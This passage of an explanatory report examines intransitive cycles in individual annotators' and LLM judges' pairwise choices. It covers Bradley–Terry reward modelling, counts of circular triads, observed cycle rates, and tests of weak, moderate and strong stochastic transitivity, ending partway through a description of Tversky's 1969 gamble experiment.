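# Intransitive cycles in individual annotators' pairwise choices

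## Pairwise choices, cycles and what a single ranking requires

An intransitive cycle is a set of pairwise choices in which following the preferences from one item to the next leads back to the first. Suppose a chatbot drafts three answers to a question about why a loaf of bread failed to rise. An annotator, whose job is to judge such answers, compares them two at a time. She picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Each choice looks sensible by itself, but no ranking of the three answers agrees with all of them. The order A, B, C contradicts her last choice, and every other order contradicts at least one.

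Psychologists have used pairwise comparisons for measurement since 1927, when L. L. Thurstone proposed using them to place items on a scale. AI developers now collect them in bulk, partly because people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Both fields usually then turn the choices into a ranking or a score for each item, and cycles make this difficult.

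### The basic terms

Transitivity is the rule that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as by far the most discussed logical property of preferences. A cycle breaks this rule. Cycles can involve three or more items, but researchers usually count only circular triads, which are cycles of exactly three. This misses little, because when every pair has been compared, any longer cycle contains a circular triad. Suppose an annotator compares every pair among four answers and chooses A over B, B over C, C over D, and D over A. She must also choose between A and C. If she chooses C, then A, B and C form a triad. If she chooses A, then A, C and D form one.

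In a forced choice, the annotator must pick one option and cannot declare a tie. Lambert's textbook on training language models from preferences, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, from Anthropic's early work, with no tie option. Even the eight-point answers are reduced to which response won before they are used for training. An annotator who finds all three bread answers equally good has no preference to report, but forced choice makes her report three anyway, and these may happen to form a cycle. *Transitivity of Preferences*, a critical review of experiments by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, counts this among the main obstacles to testing transitivity.

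People also answer the same question differently on different occasions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants judged pairs of AI responses in two sessions and preferred the same response both times in only 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Because one recorded choice is weak evidence of a preference, researchers prefer to work with the choice probability P(x,y), the chance that a given annotator picks x over y when she sees the pair repeatedly. Under forced choice, P(x,y) + P(y,x) = 1. If there were no ties and every pair had a favourite with a choice probability of 0.8, two sessions would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 of the time, the same rate as in the study.

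A cycle can occur in an annotator's three recorded choices or in the probabilities behind them. The probabilities form a cycle when P(A,B), P(B,C) and P(C,A) all exceed one half, where P(A,B) is the probability that the annotator chooses A over B. An annotator whose probabilities follow a ranking can still produce a cycle in the recorded choices by chance.

### Why a score for each item rules out cycles

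If each answer has a score, s(A), s(B) and s(C), and the annotator always prefers the answer with the higher score, cycles are impossible, because if s(A) > s(B) and s(B) > s(C), then s(A) > s(C). To match the bread choices, the scores would have to satisfy s(A) > s(B) > s(C) > s(A), which would make s(A) larger than itself. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that transitivity matters because nearly all theories of decision-making rely on utility, a number for how much someone values an option, and utility requires transitivity.

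Conversely, any complete ranking of a finite set of items yields a utility function, as Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) note in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. The worst item gets 1, the next 2, and so on. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved a version of this for groups of annotators. If no pair splits the group exactly evenly, a score that is higher for the majority's choice in every pair exists if and only if the majority choices contain no cycle. The proof does not depend on how a difference in scores translates into a probability, so changing that formula would not make such a score possible when there is a cycle.

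Real annotators do not follow their scores without fail, and most statistical models therefore attach a probability to each choice. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. (Ernst Zermelo had worked out the same thing for chess tournaments in the 1920s.) Each item x has one score s(x), and

P(x,y) = e^s(x) / (e^s(x) + e^s(y)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(x) − s(y))).

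The last expression is the logistic function of the score difference. Only this difference matters, so adding ten to every score does not change the choice probabilities. When two options have equal scores, each is chosen with probability 0.5. The higher-scoring option is chosen with probability of about 0.73 if it leads by one point and about 0.88 if it leads by two.

If bread answers A, B and C have Bradley–Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0, the annotator picks A over B with probability 0.73, B over C with probability 0.73, and A over C with probability 0.88. If her three choices are independent, they will form a cycle about 13% of the time. Her recorded choices can therefore be cyclic even though, under the model, she is always more likely to pick the answer with the higher score.

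The Bradley–Terry model rules out more than cycles. Under the model, the log odds of each choice, ln(P(x,y) / P(y,x)), equal s(x) − s(y), so they cancel around any loop: (s(A) − s(B)) + (s(B) − s(C)) + (s(C) − s(A)) = 0. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that an exact Bradley–Terry score exists if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle of pairs. An annotator with P(A,B), P(B,C) and P(A,C) all equal to 0.7 has a consistent ranking, ABC, but fails this condition, because the first two probabilities would require P(A,C) to be about 0.84. A bad fit to Bradley–Terry therefore does not prove that there is a cycle. In *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert calls the model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

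AI developers use this approximation to train reward models. A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one score. For each training example, an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The network scores both, and training adjusts it to reduce −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is the network's score and σ is the logistic function. This makes the recorded choice more probable under Bradley–Terry. The developers then train the chatbot to write responses that score highly, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many teams avoid the cost of human data by using an LLM judge, a language model that compares the responses in a person's place. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes such judges serving as the reward signal in training.

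A reward model gives every response a single number, so it cannot reproduce a cycle even if its training data contain one. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert traces the justification for a single score to the utility theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. Transitivity is one of the theorem's axioms. Lambert doubts that human preferences satisfy these axioms, partly because preferences can be intransitive in complex comparisons.

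### One annotator or several

Training sets usually pool the choices of many people, and pooling can create a cycle that none of them holds. Take three annotators whose rankings, from best to worst, are ABC, BCA and CAB. Each is perfectly transitive. Now count the votes on each pair:

| Annotator's ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | A | B | A |
| BCA | B | B | C |
| CAB | A | C | C |
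| Majority | A, 2 of 3 | B, 2 of 3 | C, 2 of 3 |

A beats B with two thirds of the votes, B beats C with two thirds, and C beats A with two thirds. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the eighteenth-century voting theorist. The log odds also fail the Bradley–Terry condition that they sum to zero around a cycle, since each is ln 2 and the total is about 2.08. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses a three-voter example of cyclic group preferences to show that a group may have no option that beats every other in a majority vote.

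Some pooled cycles do less damage. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses, where three beat one another in a circle and the fourth beats each of them by a narrow majority. Someone who only wants the best response can ignore that cycle. But cycles of some kind are hard to avoid in a large pool. When Liu and colleagues simulated different ways of dividing a population among the six possible rankings of three responses, about 6% of the divisions produced a majority cycle. They also proved that with three or more annotators who draw their rankings at random, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% as the number of responses grows. This holds even if some responses are more popular than others, within fixed bounds.

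The pooled totals cannot show whether any individual annotator's choices are cyclic. Three annotators who each picked A over B, B over C and C over A two times in three would produce the same two-thirds majorities as the annotators in the table. Liu and colleagues assume that each person has a strict ranking, arguing that cyclic preferences would make it impossible to align a model even with a single individual. That difficulty is a reason to hope that people have strict rankings, but it is hardly evidence for the assumption.

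Pooling can also hide a cycle. If we pool the bread annotator's cyclic choices with those of two colleagues who both rank the answers ABC, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, which is a consistent ranking.

To find a cycle within one annotator's choices, a researcher needs to know who made each choice, and the same annotator must have judged all three pairs in a set of three items. Many ways of assigning work don't meet the second condition. Feng and colleagues meet both in their test of LLM judges, where a single judge compares all 15 pairs among six answers to a question and sees each pair in both orders. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of the theory, lists intransitive preferences and disagreement between annotators as separate ways in which Bradley–Terry can fail.

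### Three readings of one annotator's cycle

The annotator who made the three choices about bread may hold one ranking throughout, in which case at least one of the recorded choices was an error. Or she may have followed a ranking each time, but one that changed between choices, so that she cared most about accuracy when she compared A with B and more about tone when she later compared C with A. Her preference may also be cyclic itself, with different qualities of the answers deciding different pairs, and she would then make the same three choices again tomorrow for the same reasons.

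Her three choices fit all of these accounts equally well. Researchers also disagree about cycles in language models' choices. Chawla and colleagues report that researchers usually treat these cycles as noise around one ordering, and argue for a mixture of several orderings instead. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* explains cycles in human preferences as the result of different attributes dominating different comparisons.

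Error is the most convenient explanation for someone who has to use the data, because it makes the cycle a measurement problem. Asking the annotator again several times and taking her more frequent choice on each pair should remove the cycle as the repeats accumulate, so long as she errs less than half the time. Giving each answer a single score then discards none of her real preferences. If there is no budget for repeats, reversing one choice restores a ranking, but the three choices alone don't show which one was the mistake.

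If she was moving between rankings, every choice was correct when she made it, and deleting one discards an accurate report. Asking her again may not help either. If she spends a third of her time with each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, she will choose A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, as with the three annotators. Regenwetter and colleagues also note that one person at different moments can behave like a divided electorate. A single score would then describe an average that doesn't match her ranking at any of those moments. The user would do better to find out what changed her ranking (perhaps the instructions, or something she had just read) or to fit several rankings, and would still have to decide which of them the chatbot should serve.

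If an annotator's preferences are cyclic, repeating the comparisons only makes the cycle more certain. Any ranking of the answers contradicts at least one of those preferences, so the faithful approach is to keep the pairwise probabilities and train on them directly, as some alternatives to reward models do. But someone must still choose one answer to send to the baker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A gives no guidance on which to choose when all three are available. The rule for choosing one therefore has to come from somewhere other than the annotator's choices.

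## Counting cycles and how often they are found

Errors, shifting rankings and cyclic preferences can all produce cycles in an annotator's choices, and telling these causes apart requires first counting the cycles. The standard method dates from 1940, when Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith showed how to calculate the number of circular triads from the number of comparisons each item won.

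### Circular triads and the coefficient of consistence

Suppose an annotator compares every pair among n items under forced choice. There are C(n,3) = n(n−1)(n−2)/6 ways to pick three of the items. If her choices among the three are transitive, exactly one item beats both of the others. If they form a circular triad, each item wins once and none beats both. An item with a wins beats both others in C(a,2) = a(a−1)/2 sets of three, because that is the number of pairs among the items it beat. Adding these up over all items counts every transitive set once, and the remaining sets are circular:

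d = C(n,3) − Σ C(a_i,2),

where d is the number of circular triads and a_i is the number of wins for item i.

In an example with five answers to the bread question, A to E, the annotator prefers A to all the others and all the others to E. Among the other three, she picks B over C, C over D, and D over B. The answers have 4, 2, 2, 2 and 0 wins, respectively. Five answers make ten sets of three. A beats both others in C(4,2) = 6 of these sets, B, C and D each do so in one, and E does so in none. That makes nine transitive sets, which leaves d = 10 − 9 = 1 circular triad, consisting of B, C and D.

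The count is largest when the wins are spread as evenly as possible. The maximum is (n³ − n)/24 for an odd number of items and (n³ − 4n)/24 for an even number. For five items it is 5, which happens when every item wins twice. Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistence compares the count with this maximum:

ζ = 1 − d/d_max.

The coefficient of consistence is 1 when there are no circular triads and 0 when there are as many as possible. An annotator with one circular triad out of a possible five has a coefficient of 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

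An annotator who flipped a coin for every choice would usually score above 0. The three choices among items A, B and C can come out in eight ways, and two of these are circular (A over B over C over A, and the reverse). Coin flips therefore produce C(n,3)/4 circular triads on average for n items. For five items this is 2.5 triads, or a coefficient of 0.5. For 30 items the coefficient would be about 0.09.

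With five items, even a high coefficient is weak evidence that the annotator has a ranking. The ten forced choices can come out in 1,024 ways, of which 120 contain no circular triad and another 120 contain exactly one, so someone choosing at random would score 0.8 or better about 23% of the time. With eight items, random choices would produce a perfect ranking about once in 6,700 attempts. *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024), a study of where people like to see the labels on maps, calculates the coefficient for each participant, using software that also gives the number of circular triads expected from random choices.

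Many studies report the share of triads that are circular instead of the coefficient. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert one into the other. With many items, at most about a quarter of all triads can be circular, so the coefficient is close to 1 minus four times the share. A coefficient of 0.8 means about 5% of triads are circular if there are hundreds of items, but 10% if there are five.

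### Ties and missing pairs

The formula assumes that every comparison has a winner. Kułakowski (2017) explains in *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* that two more patterns break transitivity if the annotator may declare ties. In one, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. In the other, A beats B and B beats C, but A ties with C. Ties also change the maximum. Four items contain four sets of three, and at most two of these can be circular under forced choice, but all four can break transitivity when ties are allowed.

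Neither of these patterns is a cycle as this report uses the word, and the first may not be a mistake. An annotator may see no difference between A and B or between B and C, yet notice the larger difference between A and C. Counting such patterns can greatly raise the rate. Hui and Berberich (2021), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, paid online workers to say which of two web documents was more relevant to a search query, and combined at least three workers' answers for each pair. Under forced choice, 96% of sets of three documents were transitive. When other workers could also call the documents equivalent, only 75% were. The drop was due to ties, as 98% of the sets without a tie were transitive, but only 32% of those with two or three.

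The same problem affects studies of LLM judges. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that ties account for 85–90% of transitivity violations. *TrustJudge* (2025), which proposes a way to make LLM judges more consistent, counts both kinds of tie violation along with cycles. It also reports the share of larger groups of responses that contain at least one violation, so its percentages will be higher than the share of triads that are circular.

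Missing comparisons also make the win totals unusable, since an item may have few wins only because the annotator rarely saw it. A researcher can instead calculate what share of the sets of three with all their comparisons are circular. Pokharel and colleagues show that this estimate is unbiased if which pairs are skipped doesn't depend on the annotator's answers. But complete sets quickly become scarce as more pairs are skipped. If each pair has a 40% chance of being included, a set of three has only a 0.4³ = 6.4% chance of being complete.

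Some procedures assume transitivity and skip pairs whose results can be inferred from earlier answers. Hui and Berberich note that this assumption cuts the number of comparisons from roughly n² to roughly n log n, a large saving when annotators are paid for each one. But a procedure that records A over B and B over C, and therefore skips A and C, cannot record a cycle among the three, even if the annotator's preferences are cyclic.

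### Who made the three choices

Pooled choices can form a cycle that no single annotator holds, so a circular triad is evidence about an annotator only if she made all three choices herself. Crowdsourcing rarely meets this condition. Hui and Berberich's forced-choice experiment had 792 pairs of documents, and the average worker made 55 judgments. If the pairs were assigned at random, such a worker would complete about one of the 2,640 possible triads. Hui and Berberich had too few triads from single workers to analyse, which is partly why they used the combined answers. Their figure of 96% therefore depends on agreement between workers as well as on each worker's consistency.

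There seems to be no published count of the public preference datasets that would let a researcher check triads within annotators, but the way developers build these datasets suggests there are few. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) assembled 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions in *LFQA-HP-1M*, and two of their three sources show the difficulty. In Chatbot Arena, a user sees answers from two chatbots and picks one, so there is no third answer to complete a triad. SHP-2 takes its preferences from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where a comment counts as preferred to an earlier one if it has a higher score, so no single person made the choice. Because the scores are numbers, these preferences cannot form a cycle, even if the voters' own preferences do. The same is true of any dataset whose creators converted ratings or rankings into pairs.

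Researchers can still have a model compare the responses in such datasets again. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) looks for intransitive choices this way, using Llama 3 models to judge responses from two public datasets, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. The results apply to the models' choices, not to those of the annotators who supplied the original preferences.

### Why the count is a poor measure of distance from a ranking

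An annotator with 100 circular triads can be as close to having a ranking as an annotator with only one. Regenwetter and colleagues show this with two examples, each involving 102 shapes numbered from 0 to 101 and a person who prefers the higher number in every pair but one. With octagons, the exception is that he prefers 0 to 2, which creates one circular triad (2 over 1, 1 over 0, and 0 over 2). With triangles, the exception is that he prefers 0 to 101. This creates 100 circular triads, one for each triangle from 1 to 100, because he prefers 101 to that triangle, that triangle to 0, and 0 to 101. In both examples, reversing the one exceptional choice would remove every circular triad.

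Reversing one choice in a perfect ranking creates a circular triad for each item ranked between the two being compared. With only five items, the coefficient therefore depends heavily on which choice is reversed. Suppose the annotator's ranking is ABCDE. If she reverses her choice between A and B, she has simply given a different ranking, and her coefficient is 1. If she reverses her choice between A and C, there is one triad and the coefficient is 0.8. If she reverses her choice between A and E, there are three triads and the coefficient is 0.4. An alternative is to count the minimum number of choices one would have to reverse to leave no cycle, which is 1 for both the octagons and the triangles.

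Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a count of zero cycles is a sign of transitivity, but they object to treating a higher count as greater intransitivity. They note that a group with few cycles can violate a statistical model of transitive preferences when a group with many more does not.

The coefficient also doesn't measure whether the annotator would give the same answers again. Pokharel and colleagues describe a method that draws a new random ranking every time and answers every comparison according to it. It always scores 1, although its rankings are unrelated. A method that repeats the same cyclic choices every time would score badly but be perfectly stable. A low coefficient therefore doesn't distinguish carelessness from stable cyclic preferences, and an annotator whose ranking keeps changing can still get a high one.

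### Rates in people

Some of the best figures for individuals come from questionnaires about why students go to university. In *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, Tyumeneva and Vergeles (2021) gave 250 students nine reasons for studying. Three concerned interest in the subject, three practical benefits such as a diploma, and three the company of other people. The students made 27 forced choices between reasons of different kinds, which gave 27 triads with one reason of each kind.

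On average, 5% of a student's triads were circular, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. If every student had a strict ranking and made independent errors, an error rate of about 5% per choice would be enough to produce that average. About 60% of the students had no circular triads, while 44% of one student's triads were circular. Tyumeneva and Vergeles took this uneven spread as a sign that the cycles were not purely random. The spread does rule out every student choosing by coin flip, but some students may simply have been more careless than others. Each choice also belonged to three triads, so a single slip could create several cycles.

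They then repeated the questionnaire with 94 other students, who could call two reasons equally important. If cycles arise because two motives are almost equally strong, this option should remove many of them. The rate of violations was 4%, hardly lower than before, and Tyumeneva and Vergeles concluded that the students' order of motives probably varied between situations. But the two rates are not directly comparable. With three possible answers to each question, 14 of the 27 possible patterns for a triad break transitivity, so random answers would produce violations 52% of the time instead of 25%. Relative to chance, the students did considerably better when they could declare ties. Among the students who broke transitivity, those who used the "equally" option more also had more violations (a correlation of 0.74), as one would expect if closely matched motives were the cause.

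A second study also estimated how many violations to expect when a cycle is impossible. Tyumeneva, Sudorgina and colleagues (2022), in *Ordering motivation and Likert scale ratings*, analysed answers from 247 students who compared reasons for attending class, again with ties available. Of 2,223 triads, 178 (8%) broke transitivity, all of them from 80 students. As a baseline, the same students compared themselves, their mother and their best friend by age, height and weight, and on average 2.6% of these answers broke transitivity.

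If a student's mother is heavier than a friend and the friend is heavier than the student, the mother must be heavier than the student, so all of that 2.6% must come from slips, ignorance of the facts or inconsistent use of the tie option. The gap between 2.6% and 8% could reflect shifting or cyclic preferences, but does not demonstrate them, since comparing two of one's own motives is probably harder than comparing two people's heights. Some students also read the statements differently from the researchers. When Tyumeneva and colleagues asked them to sort the reasons by type, 38% put some in a different category from the intended one, and these students were more likely to break transitivity or declare ties.

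Rates in other studies vary with the task. In an experiment by Carterette and colleagues, cited by Hui and Berberich, six trained judges compared documents under forced choice. Of the sets of three documents, 99% were transitive overall, and no judge fell below 98%. In a study by Morris, cited by Tyumeneva and Vergeles, people compared themselves and others on signs of neuroticism and failed to keep a consistent order in 12–25% of cases. Peterson and Brown (1998), in *Economic valuation by the method of paired comparison*, conclude that people's choices among goods and sums of money support transitivity.

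None of these people compared chatbot responses, and there seems to be no similar published rate for people who did. Two chatbot answers about bread may differ in accuracy, length and tone at once, so neither the trained judges' rate nor the students' is an obvious guide to how often an annotator's choices would be circular.

### Rates in LLM judges

Complete sets of comparisons are much easier to get from an LLM judge, because a researcher can ask one model about every pair. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, did this with 30 articles from SummEval, a public collection of article summaries that people had already scored. Each article had summaries from eight computer systems. Four models compared all 28 pairs of summaries for every article on each of four criteria, and Gupta and Kumar asked each question three times, for a total of 40,320 questions. Eight summaries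 make 56 triads per article.

The middle columns of the table give the average percentage of triads that were circular. The last column gives the percentage for the article on which each judge did worst when judging coherence.

| Judge | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Worst article (coherence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 7.1 |
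| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 14.3 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 30.4 |

The average rates of circular triads are low, but between 33% and 67% of articles had at least one, depending on the judge and criterion. Gupta and Kumar argue that the averages understate how widespread the inconsistency is. So many articles are affected partly because each has 56 triads, so even a rate of 2.2% means more than one circular triad per article on average. If Qwen's circular triads for coherence had been spread across articles at random, about 70% of articles would have had at least one, whereas 50% did.

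Mistral's average was only 4.1%, but for one article 17 of its 56 triads were circular. The maximum for eight items is 20, and coin flips would produce 14 on average, so Mistral's choices on that article were no more consistent than chance.

Gupta and Kumar's average cycle rates suggest that the choice of judge matters more than the criterion, although they conclude the opposite. Averaged over the four criteria, the rate ranges from 1.6% for Llama to 3.5% for Mistral, while the rates for the criteria, averaged over the four judges, range only from 2.1% to 2.9%. Fluency has the highest rate, perhaps because nearly all of the summaries were fluent and the judges had little to choose between.

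They next tested whether removing the cycles would produce a better ranking of the eight systems. They found the smallest set of choices that, if reversed, would leave no cycles, ranked the systems accordingly, and compared the result with the ranking from human scores for coherence. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Compared with ranking by number of wins, removing the cycles raised agreement from 0.571 to 0.643 for Llama, lowered it from 0.714 to 0.643 for GPT-4o-mini, and made no difference for the other two. With eight systems, a change of that size corresponds to one pair switching order.

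Gupta and Kumar take this to mean that the cycles are sparse noise. The result does show that someone who only wants to rank these eight systems can largely ignore the cycles. It is weaker evidence about what causes them, because the ranking combines choices about 30 articles. Stable cyclic preferences that differed from one article to the next could cancel out just as errors do.

Other studies have found higher rates. Jahan and colleagues asked three models to choose between long answers to questions, and took each model's most frequent choice out of three attempts. The rate of violations was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5-flash. These rates may exclude some triads. If a judge prefers B to both A and C, its choice between A and C cannot create a cycle, and Jahan and colleagues class such a triad as not testable. Excluding these triads would raise the rate.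 For a judge choosing at random, it would rise from 25% to 33%.

The three models agreed with human preferences almost equally often, between 68% and 69% of the time, even though Gemini's rate of violations was more than three times GPT-4o's. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that judges that reasoned in writing before comparing two responses were more accurate than judges that answered straight away, but also more intransitive. It also reports a rate of only 2.0% for GPT-4o on a different dataset, less than half of what Jahan and colleagues found, so a model's rate depends on the responses being compared and the method used.

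Pokharel and colleagues had three small models decide who should get help first. Each comparison was between two households in St. Louis that had applied for homelessness services or two patients arriving at an emergency department. The coefficients of consistence ranged from about 0.79 (about 5% of triads circular) to about 0.93 (about 2%). Llama-3-8B had the highest coefficient on all four datasets. Qwen2.5-7B had the lowest on three of them, but its rankings were the most stable on all four when the researchers rebuilt them from a fresh sample of pairs.

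They also noticed that the share of circular triads stayed about the same as they added more households or patients. This is not evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, because they drew random subsets from a fixed group of cases, and under any model the expected share in a random subset equals the share in the whole group. They concluded that the models' errors do not follow the Bradley–Terry pattern of being rarer for items further apart, because the share falls quickly towards zero in the version of Bradley–Terry they used for comparison. But that version spaces the items evenly, so each new item extends the range of scores.

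In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), models chose between situations that violated different moral principles, such as authority. The situations had six levels of severity, and the models saw each pair in both orders. At the four most severe levels, Llama 4's choices broke transitivity in seven of the eight tests. Each of those seven tests contained only one or two intransitive triads out of the 35 possible with seven principles, so the overall rate was about 3%. As with the summaries, most sets contained cycles even though the rate was low. One group of three principles formed a cycle in both orders at the most severe level, and again at the next level. Independent errors would seldom produce a cycle among the same three principles three times, although this would be more likely if the model ranked them nearly equally.

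Nearly all the models with published rates here date from 2024 or 2025, but the problem may persist in the stronger judges of late 2026. *Pair Difficulty Matters* cites evidence that inconsistency does not fall steadily as judges become more capable. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes cycles as a pervasive problem with LLM judges. Instead of relying on one judge, it combines several and estimates how reliable each one is. *Pair Difficulty Matters* also cites work by Xu and colleagues showing that violations concentrate on pairs of similar quality. A judge that rarely produces cycles when it compares good answers with bad ones may therefore produce many more when all the answers are good.

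## Testing weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity

A circular triad in a single round of choices may be due to chance. To find out whether an annotator's preferences follow a ranking, a researcher has to estimate the annotator's choice probabilities, decide which probabilities are compatible with a ranking, and distinguish real violations from sampling error. Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity are three standard criteria for compatibility. Sampling error has proved harder to deal with, and researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same data in an experiment on gambles that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969.

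### Why the same annotator must judge each pair many times

If an annotator compares A and B once, the only possible estimates of P(A,B) are 0 and 1. If she compares them twice, as the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did, 0.5 becomes possible too. Even with 20 comparisons, an annotator who picks A with probability 0.6 has about a 24% chance of picking it 10 times or fewer, which would make her preference look absent or reversed. With 100 comparisons, the chance that she picks A no more than half the time falls to about 3%.

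Asking 20 annotators once each is much easier than asking one annotator 20 times, but pooled percentages don't reveal any individual's choice probabilities. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, gives an example from an experiment on snacks. The participants as a group chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61% of the time. One might expect the last figure to be the highest, since those two snacks are furthest apart in the group's ranking. But four groups of people who never waver would produce exactly these percentages:

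| Share of people | Fixed ranking |
|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks |
| 23% | Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's |

The repeated judgments also need to be independent. An annotator who recognises a pair and repeats her earlier answer has judged it only once, and her choice probabilities will look closer to 0 or 1 than they are. Researchers therefore mix in other pairs as decoys. Hiding the repeats is probably harder with chatbot answers than with gambles, because a paragraph of text is easier to remember than a sum of money and some odds. The test is also a lot of work, since judging every pair among five answers 20 times takes 200 comparisons before adding any decoys.

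### The three conditions

Suppose P(x,y) and P(y,z) are both at least one half, so the annotator tends to prefer x to y and y to z. The conditions differ in how often she must then choose x over z:

- **Weak stochastic transitivity:** P(x,z) ≥ 1/2
- **Moderate stochastic transitivity:** P(x,z) ≥ the smaller of P(x,y) and P(y,z)
- **Strong stochastic transitivity:** P(x,z) ≥ the larger of P(x,y) and P(y,z)

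An annotator satisfies a condition only if it holds for every set of three items. The table applies the conditions to five sets of probabilities, the last three from Si, and adds the Bradley–Terry model for comparison.

| P(A,B) | P(B,C) | P(A,C) | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.84 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (rounded) |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
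| 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.61 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | No | No | No | No |

Strong stochastic transitivity makes sense if an annotator's choice probabilities depend only on how much better one item is than another. A is further above C than it is above B, so she should choose A over C at least as reliably as over B. But some pairs may be harder to compare than others. An annotator might easily choose between two bread answers that are identical except for one wrong oven temperature, but hesitate when she compares either with an answer in a different style. Si notes that only the weaker conditions need hold when some pairs are harder to compare. An annotator with the probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 may have a clear ranking, ABC, and find A and C difficult to compare.

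The Bradley–Terry model satisfies all three conditions. If s(x) ≥ s(y) ≥ s(z), the score difference between x and z is the sum of the other two differences, so it is at least as large as either. The logistic function rises with the score difference, so P(x,z) is at least as large as both other probabilities. The same argument works for any model in which the choice probability rises with the difference between two scores, including Thurstone's, which uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic function. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) sets out the full hierarchy: models with one score per item, such as Bradley–Terry and Thurstone, satisfy the strong condition, which implies the moderate one, which implies the weak one.

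The conditions also differ in how much they exclude. If we drew the three probabilities for A, B and C at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, 75% of draws would satisfy the weak condition, 50% the moderate and 25% the strong. Practically none would satisfy the exact equality that Bradley–Terry requires. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2026) calls stochastic transitivity a relatively strong assumption, although most statistical models of pairwise comparisons make it.

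Most tests concern the weak condition, because violating it means that the probabilities themselves form a cycle. An annotator who holds one ranking and errs less than half the time on every pair satisfies the condition, so a real violation rules out that explanation. However, an annotator who divides her time equally between the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB also violates it, as the last row of the table shows. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore argue that a violation of weak stochastic transitivity does not demonstrate intransitive preferences. Satisfying the weak condition also doesn't guarantee that a mixture of rankings could produce the probabilities. For example, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 satisfy it, but no mixture could produce them because they violate the triangle inequality.

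### Tversky's experiment

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, wanted to know whether he could produce reliable violations of weak stochastic transitivity, not how common they are. He listed seven earlier experiments on preferences, none of which had found a significant violation. His Experiment 1 used five gambles, each offering a chance to win some money and otherwise paying nothing:

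| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payoff | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw each gamble on a card that gave the payoff as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so they could not calculate exact expected values. Tversky expected some participants to choose by payoff when two gambles were adjacent in the list and by odds when they were far apart. They would then prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but also e to a.

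He looked for such people in a preliminary session with 18 Harvard undergraduates. Each student judged the four neighbouring pairs and the pair a and e, three times per pair. To qualify, a student had to choose the higher payoff at least twice in at least three of the neighbouring pairs, and choose e over a at least twice. Eight students qualified. Someone flipping a coin would qualify about 16% of the time, so about three of the 18 would be expected to qualify by chance.

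The eight then came to five weekly sessions. In each session they judged all ten pairs four times, for a total of 20 choices per pair over the five weeks. Tversky randomised the order of the pairs and the side on which each gamble appeared, and mixed in ten pairs of other gambles as decoys. Participants had to pick one gamble from each pair. At the end of a session they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

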